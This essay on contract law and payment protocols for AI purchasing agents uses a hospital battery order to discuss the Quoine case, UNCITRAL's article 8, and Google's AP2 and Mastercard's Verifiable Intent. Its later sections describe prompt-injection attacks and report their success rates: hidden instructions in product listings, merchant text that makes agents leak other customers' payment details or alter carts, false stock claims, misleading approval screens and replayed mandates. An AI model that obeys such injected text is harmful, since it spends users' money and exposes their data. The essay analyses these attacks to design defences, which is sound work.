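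Such an agreement supplies some of what the 02:14 order lacked. People with authority would sign the main contract, and their signatures would show that the hospital had accepted automated orders in general, but not that anyone had approved this one. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner acknowledge that the agreement also cannot bind outsiders or make a contract valid where the law says otherwise.

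The definition of an eligible system could also cause trouble. Suppose the contract lists "Purchasing agent 4.1" and the vendor installs version 4.2 overnight. The next order might come from an ineligible system without anyone at the hospital noticing the change, and under the strictest option the hospital would have to cover the supplier's losses. The supplier could prove that the system was ineligible only if the order or the hospital's records identified the version.

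## When the software does what nobody expected

A hospital and a supplier that never made such an agreement have to fall back on the general law when an agent places an order that nobody wanted. The result depends partly on what went wrong. The battery order could go wrong in at least three ways:

- Wrong input: the technician means 400 but types 4,000, and the agent orders 4,000.
- Faulty program: she types 400, but the supplier's order form counts boxes of ten. The agent enters 400 in that field and so orders 4,000 batteries.
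- Surprising result from a working system: she asks for 400 batteries, and the agent buys 400 that meet every limit but don't fit the hospital's pumps.

If the agent runs on a language model, it can be hard to tell whether an unexpected action is a fault. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually find the line of code that caused a mix-up between boxes and batteries. A language model may mix them up one night and get them right the next, even though nobody has changed anything. UNCITRAL treats unpredictability as a distinguishing feature of such systems.

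### Why a surprise doesn't cancel the order

In all three cases the order is still the hospital's, because attribution under the model law depends on who used the system, not on what that person had in mind. The opposite rule would be unfair to suppliers, because a hospital could keep the surprising orders that turned out well and disown the rest, leaving the supplier with the risk of software it didn't choose and can't inspect. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in trade bears the risk of what the system produces.

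The hospital therefore has to argue that the supplier can't enforce the order even though the hospital placed it. If the contract has no term that helps, the hospital's best argument is usually that it made a mistake. As far as the judges knew, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) was the first case in which a party raised this argument about contracts made by trading programs.

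### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers both to buy and to sell so that others have someone to trade with. A program called the Quoter fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders.

B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders already on the exchange. It couldn't run without any orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback he called a deep price. If the orders ran out, the software would offer to sell one ether for 10 bitcoin, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

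On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter, which stopped receiving outside prices and so stopped placing orders. By 19 April few orders were left on the exchange. The exchange's software calculated from these that two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine might be unable to repay it. The software then automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was B2C2's once the cheaper offers had gone.

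Thirteen trades went through at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine relied on another clause that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". But it had only posted that clause in a risk statement on its website four weeks before the trades. The court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice to make the clause part of their contracts.

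### Whose knowledge counted, and when

The remaining argument was mistake, which has two versions in Singapore law. At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. Under the more flexible rules of equity, a court can set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

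Four of the five judges considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades went through. They focused on his knowledge because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour that night followed from what he had written. They included the period after he wrote it because someone might write a program innocently, then discover a customer's mistake and leave the program running to profit from it.

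Their test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a person making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They found he had not. He chose the deep price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had already cut it from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge had called this opportunistic but not sinister. The morning email didn't help Quoine, because it showed only what Boonen knew after the trades.

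The majority also held that the borrowers had not been mistaken about a term. The programs had arrived at the price as their designers intended, and the borrowers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. The judges cited an English case in which a company settled a shipping claim believing that a vessel had finished unloading on 13 October, when it had finished on 24 October. The other side noticed the error and kept quiet. The settlement stood because the date was not one of its terms.

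B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, with damages still to be assessed. It lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening that night would have thought. He thought the answer was obvious, because Boonen had recognised a breakdown as soon as he saw the trades. He objected that the trial judge's approach would have required Quoine to show that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades, or had known that every trade at his price would be a mistake. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. The majority answered that both sides had chosen to trade without a final chance to review the terms, and that a court should not give them one afterwards.

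The majority's approach makes sense for fast markets. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, and reversing one trade in such a chain can leave somebody short on the next. Mance noted, however, that nobody had relied on those sales as a reason to let the trades stand. His question seems better suited to a purchase order for batteries, because days may pass between the order and the delivery, and cancelling before the lorry leaves usually costs little.

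The majority's test is also hard to apply to a language model, whose developers never decided what it would do with a request for batteries. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers with something like a mind of their own. But the Singapore Court of Appeal included the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", so a later court could look at what the staff who set up the hospital's agent and the supplier's order system knew.

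### The model law's optional rule

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's 2024 model law offers countries a more direct rule. The other party may not rely on what an automated system did if two conditions are met:

1. The system's user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

A supplier who can't rely on an order may be unable to claim that any contract exists. If one message about a deal is unexpected, the supplier may lose only the term in that message. The parties can agree on a different rule, and article 8 leaves in place any rules an exchange has for reversing erroneous trades.

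UNCITRAL made the article optional because existing law may already deal with surprises, and a new rule could interfere with it. The article covers unexpected actions whether they result from faulty programs, transmission errors, interference by outsiders or systems working as designed. It doesn't cover a person's own input errors, such as a typing mistake on a shopping website, which UNCITRAL handles in an earlier convention. Small surprises don't count either. During the drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one that would have led the user to refuse the contract, or to insist on fundamentally different terms, if she had known of it from the start.

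Article 8 is more generous than the Singapore rules in that it doesn't require the surprise to concern a term of the contract or the other party to have behaved badly. But it doesn't settle the disagreement between Mance and the majority. UNCITRAL explains that a court should judge the user's expectations as of the time of the action, but gives no such guidance on the other party's knowledge. It is unclear what a supplier "could reasonably be expected to have known" while its staff were asleep and its software was accepting orders. Courts might differ on whether to ask what a person would have realised on seeing the order or what the people who set up the software knew.

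### 4,000 batteries instead of 400

Suppose the agent confuses boxes with batteries. Its budget check multiplies 400 by $29.50, gets $11,800 and lets the order through. The supplier's software receives an order for 4,000 batteries, totaling $118,000, and accepts it immediately.

Under the Singapore reasoning, the hospital starts in a better position than Quoine did, because quantity is a term of the contract and the agent did not work as intended. But the hospital must also show that the supplier knew about the mistake. Suppliers generally set up their software to accept any order they can fill, not to trap customers who misread a form, so the supplier would probably win.

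The hospital would have a much stronger case if an employee of the supplier had seen the order, noticed that it was ten times the usual size, and accepted it anyway. A court can infer that she knew the order was a mistake, and deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowing. Noticing the size only at eight in the morning, hours after the software had accepted the order, would be too late.

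Under article 8, the $12,000 cap is good evidence that the hospital could not have expected a bill for $118,000. The result depends on how well the supplier knew its customer. If the hospital had bought between 300 and 500 batteries every few months for years, or had told the supplier about its cap, the supplier should probably have realised something was wrong, and the hospital would win. If this was the hospital's first order, the supplier would have had little reason to find it odd and would probably win.

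If the technician had typed 4,000 herself, the hospital might not be able to use article 8, because of the exclusion for input errors. It would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

### The right number of the wrong battery

Now suppose the agent orders 400 batteries at $29.50 from an approved supplier, but they don't fit the hospital's pumps. Under the Singapore reasoning, the supplier wins because the hospital agreed to buy that model and received it. The hospital's belief that the batteries would fit was only its reason for buying them.

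The majority took this distinction from an English case of 1871, in which a racehorse trainer wanted old oats but agreed to buy new ones after his manager had seen a sample. The judges said a buyer can't escape a contract merely because the seller knew he was mistaken about the goods, unless the seller had deceived him or promised that the oats were old. Likewise, the hospital would have a good claim if the order had asked for "400 batteries for Model P pumps", because the fit could then be part of the bargain. The technician's mention of Model P to the agent wouldn't help if the agent left it out of the order. Singapore's judges left open whether equity can give relief for mistakes that aren't about terms, but even then the hospital would have to show that the supplier behaved unconscionably.

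Article 8 gives the hospital a better chance, though the hospital would still usually lose. If the technician asked only for "device batteries", the hospital could reasonably have expected the agent to choose the wrong kind sooner or later. The hospital's argument is better if she named the pump and the agent had ordered correctly for a year. Even then, a general battery wholesaler would have no reason to know which pumps the hospital used, but a company that had sold the hospital its pumps and serviced them every spring might well know. The hospital could win against that supplier under article 8 and lose under Singapore's common-law rule.

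### Records of what people expected

These disputes depend on what particular people knew or expected at a particular time, so records that might seem routine become important evidence.

A logged limit is the simplest example. A cap that the manager entered on Monday helps show that the hospital did not expect Tuesday's order for $118,000, but it affects what the supplier should have known only if the supplier could see it. Giving the supplier only a hash of the cap would keep the figure secret, but the supplier could not tell that the order exceeded it. One compromise would be to tell suppliers the largest quantity the agent may order and keep the maximum price private. The hospital should also keep proof that suppliers received this notice, because Quoine could not rely on its cancellation clause after failing to notify its users of it properly.

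Design documents can show why software behaves as it does. Boonen had to explain to a court why he had chosen 10 bitcoin, and the judges believed him. A dated note of his reasons would have been stronger evidence than his later account. If he had written that he hoped to catch traders in a breakdown, B2C2 would probably have lost the case.

Test results can help either side. Suppose the vendor's tests found that the agent chose the wrong model in 3 of every 1,000 orders. A hospital that places 2,000 orders a year should then expect about six such errors, though not any particular one. The majority in *Quoine* were concerned with whether a programmer knew of a type of mistake, not its exact details. If a court applied the same approach to the hospital, the test results would count against it. UNCITRAL adds that technical information may not be decisive if the user couldn't readily understand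 it. To avoid seeming to reward a hospital for not testing its agent, a court could find that a reasonable hospital would have tested it.

Records of alerts matter because knowledge gained before the contract counts. If B2C2's staff had read a warning on 18 April that the exchange had broken down, and had left their software running to profit from it, B2C2 might have lost the case. But UNCITRAL acknowledges that the parties can't always get information about a system's design and operation, particularly when an outside provider runs it and the law protects the information from disclosure. A hospital that rents its agent would do well to negotiate a subscription contract that guarantees access to the logs.

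### Who must prove that the computer was wrong

The records may be wrong. Suppose the hospital's log shows an order for 400 batteries and the supplier's log shows one for 4,000. Article 8 contains no rule on who has to prove what, so a court would apply its own country's law of evidence.

The criminal courts of England and Wales have applied two opposite rules to computer evidence. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a 1984 statute required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Since 2000 the courts have presumed that the computer was working correctly. If the other side shows that it may not have been, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

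Thimbleby points out in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption speeds up litigation and helps courts avoid a technical examination of the computer. He also considers it naive, and cites the Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of people who ran local post offices were wrongly convicted on false evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. One of them, Jo Hamilton, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working.

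The Ministry of Justice attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which prevented the accused from challenging Horizon effectively. But the presumption that computers work correctly was also partly to blame, because it let prosecutors rely on Horizon without first proving that it worked, while the accused lacked the evidence to show a fault. The hospital and its supplier would be on more equal terms, because each has its own log. Presuming that both computers worked correctly would not settle their dispute, since the logs contradict each other.

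In January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence on whether to change the rule. It closed the consultation that April and promised to publish a summary of the responses. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device merely captures, such as emails, photographs and breathalyser readings. An agent's purchase order doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is a message between two businesses, like an email, but software generated it.

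The review covers only criminal cases, so it would not directly affect a dispute over an invoice. But it could matter a great deal to the technician if prosecutors accused her of fraud based on the agent's record of her asking for 4,000 batteries. To challenge that record, she might need her original instruction, the version of the agent that read it, and a list of the agent's earlier errors, all of which her employer or its vendor would hold.

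## Signed mandates for purchases made by agents

The supplier has little reason to trust a $12,000 cap that appears only on the hospital's settings page. Google and Mastercard have each published a way for a person to sign such limits in advance, so other companies can check them.

Banks already use a related method for online payments. When a customer approves a payment in her banking app, her approval applies only to that amount and payee, so a thief can't reuse it for a different payment. But the amount and payee must be set before she can approve them. If an agent will be shopping when she isn't available, she can only sign a description of the purchases she would accept, and the agent must sign for the one it makes.

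Google published its version, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

### Open and closed mandates

A mandate is a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may do for its user. AP2 has two kinds. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. The agent shows this mandate to the credential provider, typically a digital wallet that holds the user's card details. The merchant's payment processor also checks the payment mandate.

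Either kind can be open or closed. A closed mandate is for one particular purchase at its final price, while an open mandate sets limits and leaves the agent to find a purchase that fits them. A user who is present at the checkout approves the closed mandates herself, though the specification says an ordinary online checkout would often work just as well in that case. If she will be away, she approves open mandates first and the agent signs the closed ones later.

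The user approves the mandate on a "trusted surface", a screen that shows her the mandate and confirms who she is (with a fingerprint, for example). The surface could be part of a banking app, a phone's operating system or the shopping app itself, but it must not use a language model for any of its functions.

The reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a product description. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", so designers must treat every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. If the agent controlled the approval screen, an attacker who hijacked the agent could show the manager a limit of $12,000 and obtain her approval for $120,000.

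An open mandate also names the agent's public key. Only software that holds the matching secret key can sign a valid closed mandate, so a thief who copies the open mandate can't spend money with it.

### The battery order with mandates

Suppose the hospital pays by card at the checkout instead of waiting for an invoice. On Monday the agent drafts two open mandates, and a manager reads and approves them on the trusted surface. In simplified form, with invented product codes, they look like this:

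```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE
checkout.line_items         400 of item A-21, B-77 or C-50
checkout.allowed_merchants  Supplier A, Supplier B, Supplier C
agent's public key          K
expires                     Friday, 17:00

OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE
payment.amount_range        at most 1200000, USD
payment.allowed_payees      Supplier A, Supplier B, Supplier C
payment.reference           hash of the open checkout mandate
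agent's public key          K
expires                     Friday, 17:00
```

The maximum is 1,200,000, or $12,000, because this amount is in cents in AP2. Developers could easily get this wrong, since the short example in the documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents. A credential provider that read the hospital's figure as dollars would enforce a cap a hundred times too high.

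These mandates don't cover all of the hospital's original instruction. AP2 has no standard constraint for the price of a single item. The hospital doesn't need one here, because 400 batteries for at most $12,000 can't cost more than $30 each on average. But if the manager raised the total to leave room for delivery charges, the agent could spend the extra money on more expensive batteries. AP2 also has no constraint for a delivery date, since `payment.execution_date` only controls when the money moves.

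Companies can define new constraints, such as a maximum unit price. But anyone who checks a mandate must treat an unfamiliar constraint as a failure, so a new constraint is useful only with suppliers whose software supports it.

The product codes improve on the original instruction, which asked only for "device batteries", because someone now has to decide which batteries are acceptable before the manager approves the mandate. She could still approve a battery that doesn't fit the pumps, but the record would show that she approved it.

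At 02:14 on Tuesday, the agent fills a cart at Supplier B. The supplier's system signs the checkout, which lists 400 of item B-77 at $29.50 each and a total of $11,800. By signing, the supplier indicates that it will fulfil the order. The agent then signs two closed mandates with its secret key:

```
CLOSED CHECKOUT MANDATE
checkout_hash        7c1e...  (hash of the supplier's signed checkout)
sd_hash              91ab...  (hash of the open checkout mandate)

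CLOSED PAYMENT MANDATE
transaction_id       7c1e...  (the same hash of the checkout)
payee                Supplier B
payment_amount       1180000, USD
payment_instrument   hospital card ending in 4242
sd_hash              d04f...  (hash of the open payment mandate)
```

The checkout hash ties both closed mandates to the supplier's items and price. The `sd_hash` values tie the agent's purchase to the limits the manager approved on Monday, so the hospital can't change the cap afterwards without breaking the link.

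### What the supplier checks

Before it completes the order, Supplier B's software must carry out these checks:

1. The signatures are valid, the open mandate names the key that signed the closed one, and the open mandate itself comes from a signer the supplier trusts.
2. Any value already fixed in the open mandate is the same in the closed one.
3. The `checkout_hash` matches the checkout that the supplier sent.
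4. The checkout satisfies every constraint. Supplier B is on the approved list, and the cart contains exactly 400 of an acceptable item.

AP2 requires ordinary deterministic code for these checks, even if the supplier's sales agent is a language model. The supplier then returns a signed receipt with an order number or an error. If the supplier can't tell whether the purchase meets a constraint, it can ask for the user to come back and approve the purchase herself.

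The credential provider makes similar checks on the payment mandates before it releases a payment token, a single-purpose stand-in for the card. It confirms that Supplier B is an allowed payee and that 1,180,000 is less than 1,200,000. The payment processor then confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and signs its own receipt.

These checks could have prevented the accidental order for 4,000 batteries. Suppose B-77 turned out to be the code for a box of ten. An order for 400 boxes would pass the supplier's quantity check, because the mandate is for 400 of B-77. But the bill would be 11,800,000 cents, and the credential provider would refuse to release a payment that large.

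Supplier B doesn't need to know which of its competitors the hospital has approved, so AP2 uses selective disclosure. The signed mandate replaces each name on the list with a hash of the name combined with a random number, as in the earlier example of the hidden price cap. The agent reveals only Supplier B's name and number, so the supplier can confirm that it is on the list without learning the other names.

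The supplier doesn't see the $12,000 cap either, because it is in the payment mandate, which the agent sends to the payment companies. So the supplier learns how many batteries the hospital wants but not the most it would pay for them.

### What happens in a dispute

Suppose the hospital later refuses to accept the charge. AP2 lists five steps for checking the evidence:

1. Repeat the supplier's checks on the checkout mandate.
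2. Recompute the hash of the supplier's signed checkout independently.
3. Confirm that the supplier's receipt refers to this closed checkout mandate.
4. Check the payment mandate against the same checkout hash.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this closed payment mandate.

If every step succeeds, the specification treats the mandates as usable evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That slightly overstates the case for the battery order, because the manager saw the limits but not the order. Even for the limits, the evidence is reliable only if the screen displayed them accurately. A signature can't show what was on the screen, so Aviv and colleagues make faithful display a separate security requirement.

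AP2 doesn't cover how to use this evidence to resolve the dispute, how long to keep it or how to retrieve it. Mastercard's specification, Verifiable Intent, also leaves out dispute resolution. Yet when it launched, Mastercard's chief digital officer wrote that a clear audit trail would let everyone resolve disputes quickly and fairly (Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). The trail should help the parties agree on facts such as whether the cap was $12,000, but payment law and the card networks' rules determine who bears the loss.

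The evidence may also be incomplete. Aviv and colleagues point out that if a company replaces its keys and nobody records which were valid when a mandate was signed, it may be impossible to verify that mandate later. Rules that require companies to delete personal data can also destroy evidence. And if the hospital buys through an online marketplace, the mandates may name only the marketplace as the merchant, and not the seller that set the price and shipped the batteries.

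### Mastercard's three layers

*Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft specification, at version 0.1, that Mastercard developed with Google. It divides the record into three layers, each with its own signer. The lifetimes below are approximate and apply to purchases made while the user is away.

| Layer | Signer | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity, the last four digits of the card, and the public key of the user's device | 1 year |
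| 2 | User's device | The limits on the purchase and payment, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | Agent | The final purchase, for the merchant, and the final payment, for the card network | 5 minutes |

Each of the first two layers specifies the key that must be used to sign the next one. Anyone who trusts the credential provider can therefore trace the agent's signature back to the user's device. If the user is present, she signs the final purchase in layer 2. In that case layer 2 is valid for about 15 minutes, and there is no third layer.

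The short lifetimes limit the damage from theft. Someone who copies the agent's signed order for the batteries has about five minutes to misuse it. The limits in layer 2 have to last longer, because an agent might wait weeks for a price to fall.

Machines can enforce only some of what the user writes in layer 2. They check the amount, the payee and the merchant when the agent buys, and the user can also restrict which items the agent may choose. Fields such as product name, brand, colour and size are only for information. If the manager wrote that the batteries must suit Model P pumps, the system would not reject a battery that didn't fit.

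According to an individual draft on the website of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, another limit is that these constraints govern what an agent may buy and how it may pay but don't tie the purchase to the state of the world when the agent acts. For example, if a colleague had filled the hospital's battery cupboard on Monday evening, the 02:14 order would still pass every check.

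Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates the companies and Verifiable Intent as the layer that supplies evidence. The two overlap a good deal, since both name the agent's key, link the purchase to the payment with a hash, and have the user approve limits. They differ more in who signs those limits, since Verifiable Intent uses a key on the user's device to sign them, whereas AP2 also allows the company behind the agent to sign.

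### When the agent's provider signs

AP2 permits two main ways of signing mandates. In one, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential in advance, and the trusted surface uses the credential's key to sign mandates for her. In the other, the agent's provider shows her the mandate on its own screen, obtains her consent and signs with its own key. Several examples in AP2's documentation use a provider's key.

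The second arrangement is easier to set up because the user doesn't need a credential. But suppose the hospital claims its manager never approved a $12,000 limit. If she had used her own credential, the supplier could show that someone who controlled it had signed. If the provider signed, the supplier can show only that the provider vouched for her approval. In the terms used for paper signatures, the record contains the provider's certification of the manager's assent.

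The provider may be telling the truth and may have good records of its own, but it has an interest in the outcome, since the hospital might next complain that the provider's software misread her instruction. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, but the mandate doesn't show whether it did.

Even with a separate credential, the supplier must still rely on the issuer to ensure that the trusted surface prompts for consent before it signs. The advantage is that the issuer can be a bank that didn't build the agent and has less reason to defend it.

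### Using one mandate three times

The manager wanted 400 batteries, but her open mandates name three suppliers. A hijacked agent could sign an order for 400 with each of them at almost the same time. Each supplier would see a valid order, and the hospital could end up with 1,200 batteries and a bill of up to $36,000.

AP2 forbids this by barring an agent from reusing an open mandate until it receives a signed receipt rejecting the first attempt. But this rule binds the agent, which AP2's threat model treats as a possible attacker. The credential provider is in a better position to enforce the rule because it may see all three payments, but the specification permits rather than requires it to reject overlapping mandates.

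AP2 recommends that implementers put the agent's secret key behind ordinary code that checks each closed mandate before signing it. This should protect against a malicious product listing that fools the language model, but not against an attacker who controls the server where the code runs.

For repeat purchases, AP2 can limit the total budget and how often the agent may buy. To enforce these limits, someone has to keep a running total of earlier payments. Requiring credential providers to keep a similar record for single purchases, and to refuse a second payment, would close much of the gap.

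Aviv and colleagues scored the severity of replayed mandates at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 for a group of agents, which could use the same mandate at the same time. AP2 doesn't yet cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

### Attacks that leave the signatures valid

An attacker who can influence what the agent signs doesn't have to forge a signature. In an early test reported in *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2's first version and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a product's description contained hidden instructions to rank it first, that product came first in all ten runs. In ten ordinary runs, no irrelevant product came first. In another ten runs, a malicious user tried to get the agent to reveal other customers' data and succeeded twice. The test used one shopping request and one model, so it shows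 that the attacks are possible but not how common they would be.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a larger test in which the attacker was always a dishonest merchant. The test used the unmodified sample agents for AP2 version 0.2.0, running on small Google models.

| What the merchant's text does | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment details | 50 | 90% |
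| Tells the agent to alter the cart, for example by adding an item | 50 | 56% |
| Falsely claims that a cheaper product is unavailable and a dearer one replaces it | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two rates are for the most effective wording found in three rounds. Wording from the first round succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time. No real shoppers took part, so the test can't show how many people would have noticed an altered cart before approving it.

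The third attack is the hardest to block because it contains only a false statement about stock, with no instruction for a model to refuse. It succeeded between 23% and 73% of the time across 17 Google models, and the larger ones were not reliably safer. The rate was 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim with the merchant or suggest another product. A model can therefore resist this attack, but a supplier or a bank can't choose which model the hospital's agent uses.

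The agent's recommendation also depended on how it received the text. Google's consumer assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when the researchers pasted the false claim into the chat, but the more expensive one in all twelve trials when it read the same claim on a web page.

Signed limits would stop some of these attacks. Louck and colleagues applied two of AP2's constraints to manipulated purchases from 27 models. A list of allowed payees blocked all 634 payments that the attacker had redirected, and a price ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices. All 597 carts with an added item got past the ceiling because the total had not changed. AP2's line-item constraint wasn't tested here, but it should catch those carts because it requires the cart to match the approved items exactly.

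The limits are less useful against a dishonest recommendation. Suppose Supplier B sells two batteries that the manager has approved, one at $22 and one at $29.50, and its website falsely claims that the cheaper one is discontinued. The agent buys 400 of the more expensive one, which costs the hospital an extra $3,000. The order is still below $12,000, and every signature and hash is correct.

According to AP2's security guidance, constraints keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded" even if the agent chooses badly. That is true of a single order, but the loss can still reach the full cap. A manager who sets a generous cap so that orders don't fail also increases the amount a dishonest supplier can extract.

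Louck and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm whenever the agent chooses something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. In their tests, this rule flagged all 68 purchases in which the false claim had worked, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product. The other eight requests stated a budget, which the rule treats as permission to spend that much. The hospital's order also has a budget, so the rule would probably not have flagged the $29.50 batteries. Approval fatigue could also weaken the rule, because it relies on people reading the question.

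Attackers can also tamper with the limits before the user approves them. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this in a scenario where a user wants one camera for no more than $50. According to the merchant's terms, a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. The agent drafts an open payment mandate with an $80 maximum and no list of allowed payees. A second AI component is supposed to flag the difference, but after a careless update to its instructions, it accepts such differences if the context seems to justify them. The trusted surface describes the extra $30 as headroom for the checkout, the user approves, and the merchant charges $80.

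The merchant supplies the explanation on the screen in this example, although the screen itself hides nothing and doesn't run on a language model. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, state plainly if the agent is free to pay anyone, and reject a maximum above the figure the user gave. These changes would also give her a better chance to stop and think.

The camera attack was one of five demonstrations in a wider study that identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high-risk. The ratings seem fairly consistent, since eight other experts scored a sample of the threats and agreed with the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. But the ratings measure how serious an attack would be, not how often it happens, and the researchers ran the demonstrations on a system they had built themselves.

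Louck and colleagues told Google about the leak of payment details, and Google accepted it as a bug of moderate severity. When they published in September, Google was working on a fix and still reviewing their findings on false product claims.

### The move to the FIDO Alliance and use so far

In April 2026 Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, would use both as a starting point for specifications on purchases by agents. A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how people delegate tasks to agents and how services recognise those agents.

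Neither contribution is a FIDO standard yet. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes them as a foundation that members will evaluate and develop further. The final specifications could therefore settle some questions that AP2 leaves open, such as whether a credential provider must refuse a second payment under the same mandate.

There is little public evidence that people are buying things this way. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues reported that they had built their own test system because no complete public deployment or prototype of AP2 existed. Google's public code covers only part of the protocol, and AP2's sample agents use simulated payment companies, so no money moves.

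Merchants can already add AP2 to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google uses for purchases inside Gemini and its AI search. According to UCP's documentation, the merchant declares that it supports AP2 and signs the checkout, and the shopping platform then returns the two mandates for checking. But according to AP2's FAQ, support for AP2 is expected to become critical only "in the near future", when people start to delegate purchases to agents.

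In March, Mastercard planned to build Verifiable Intent within months into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. Fourez quoted supportive statements from payment companies including Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay, but gave no figures for purchases.

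## Authority passed from agent to agent

A signed mandate lets Supplier B check what the hospital's manager allowed the purchasing agent to do. But agents can pass parts of a job to other agents, and the mandate names only the purchasing agent's key.

Suppose the purchasing agent hires a price-search agent that another company runs. At 02:11 on Tuesday, three minutes before the order, the price-search agent asks Supplier B's sales agent for a price and for 400 batteries to be set aside until 06:00. Supplier B might have to turn another customer away to hold the batteries, so it wants to know whether the hospital authorized the request.

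The manager's signature doesn't show that the price-search agent has authority, because she authorised the purchasing agent and may never have heard of the price-search agent. The purchasing agent could forward a copy of the mandate, but that proves only the purchasing agent's own authority, and a stranger could have a copy too. If the purchasing agent instead lent out its secret key, the price-search agent could spend $12,000 when it only needed to ask about prices and stock, and nobody could tell afterwards which of the two had placed an order.

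Supplier B needs to see a delegation chain, the sequence of grants that passed authority from a person to the agent making the request.

### Passing on less than you received

In a sound chain, authority can only narrow, so no agent can pass on more than it received. The hospital's limits might narrow like this:

| | Manager to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to price-search agent |
|---|---|---|
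| Actions | Get prices, reserve stock, place an order | Get prices, reserve stock |
| Suppliers | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Quantity | 400 | 400 |
| Spending | $12,000 in all | Nothing |
| Expires | Friday, 17:00 | Tuesday, 06:00 |

If the price-search agent hired a third agent, it couldn't let that agent place orders or approach a fourth supplier, because it doesn't have permission to do either itself. Supplier B's sales agent works for Supplier B and gets no authority from the hospital, so it isn't part of the chain, but it should check the chain before it reserves anything.

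Narrowing limits each agent separately, so total spending can still grow, as it can when an agent reuses a mandate. The purchasing agent could let three helpers spend $12,000 each, or $36,000 in total, without giving any of them a higher limit than it received.

### One token that records every handover

Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) keeps the whole chain in the token that travels with the task. For the battery order, a simplified token might look like this at 02:11:

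```
header      issued Monday 16:00, expires Tuesday 16:00, session 8812
principal   staff number 4471
scope       intent: "Buy 400 device batteries by Friday from
                     Supplier A, B or C for at most $12,000"
            tools: quote, reserve, order
            longest chain allowed: 2 entries
signature   (covers everything above)

chain
1  purchasing agent     02:10  "Find a supplier and place the order"
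2  price-search agent   02:11  "Get prices and reserve stock"
```

The issuer, here the hospital's own system, signs the upper part when the manager authorises the task. Each agent that takes on work then adds a numbered entry with its name, the time, a summary of what it intends to do, and the entry number of the agent that handed it the work. The signature on each entry covers the original signature and every earlier entry. If someone changed entry 1, the signatures on both entries would fail verification.

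To verify the token, Supplier B's software checks that:

1. It supports this version of the protocol.
2. The token hasn't expired.
3. The original signature is valid.
4. The entries have no gaps or duplicates in their numbering.
5. The signature on every entry is valid.
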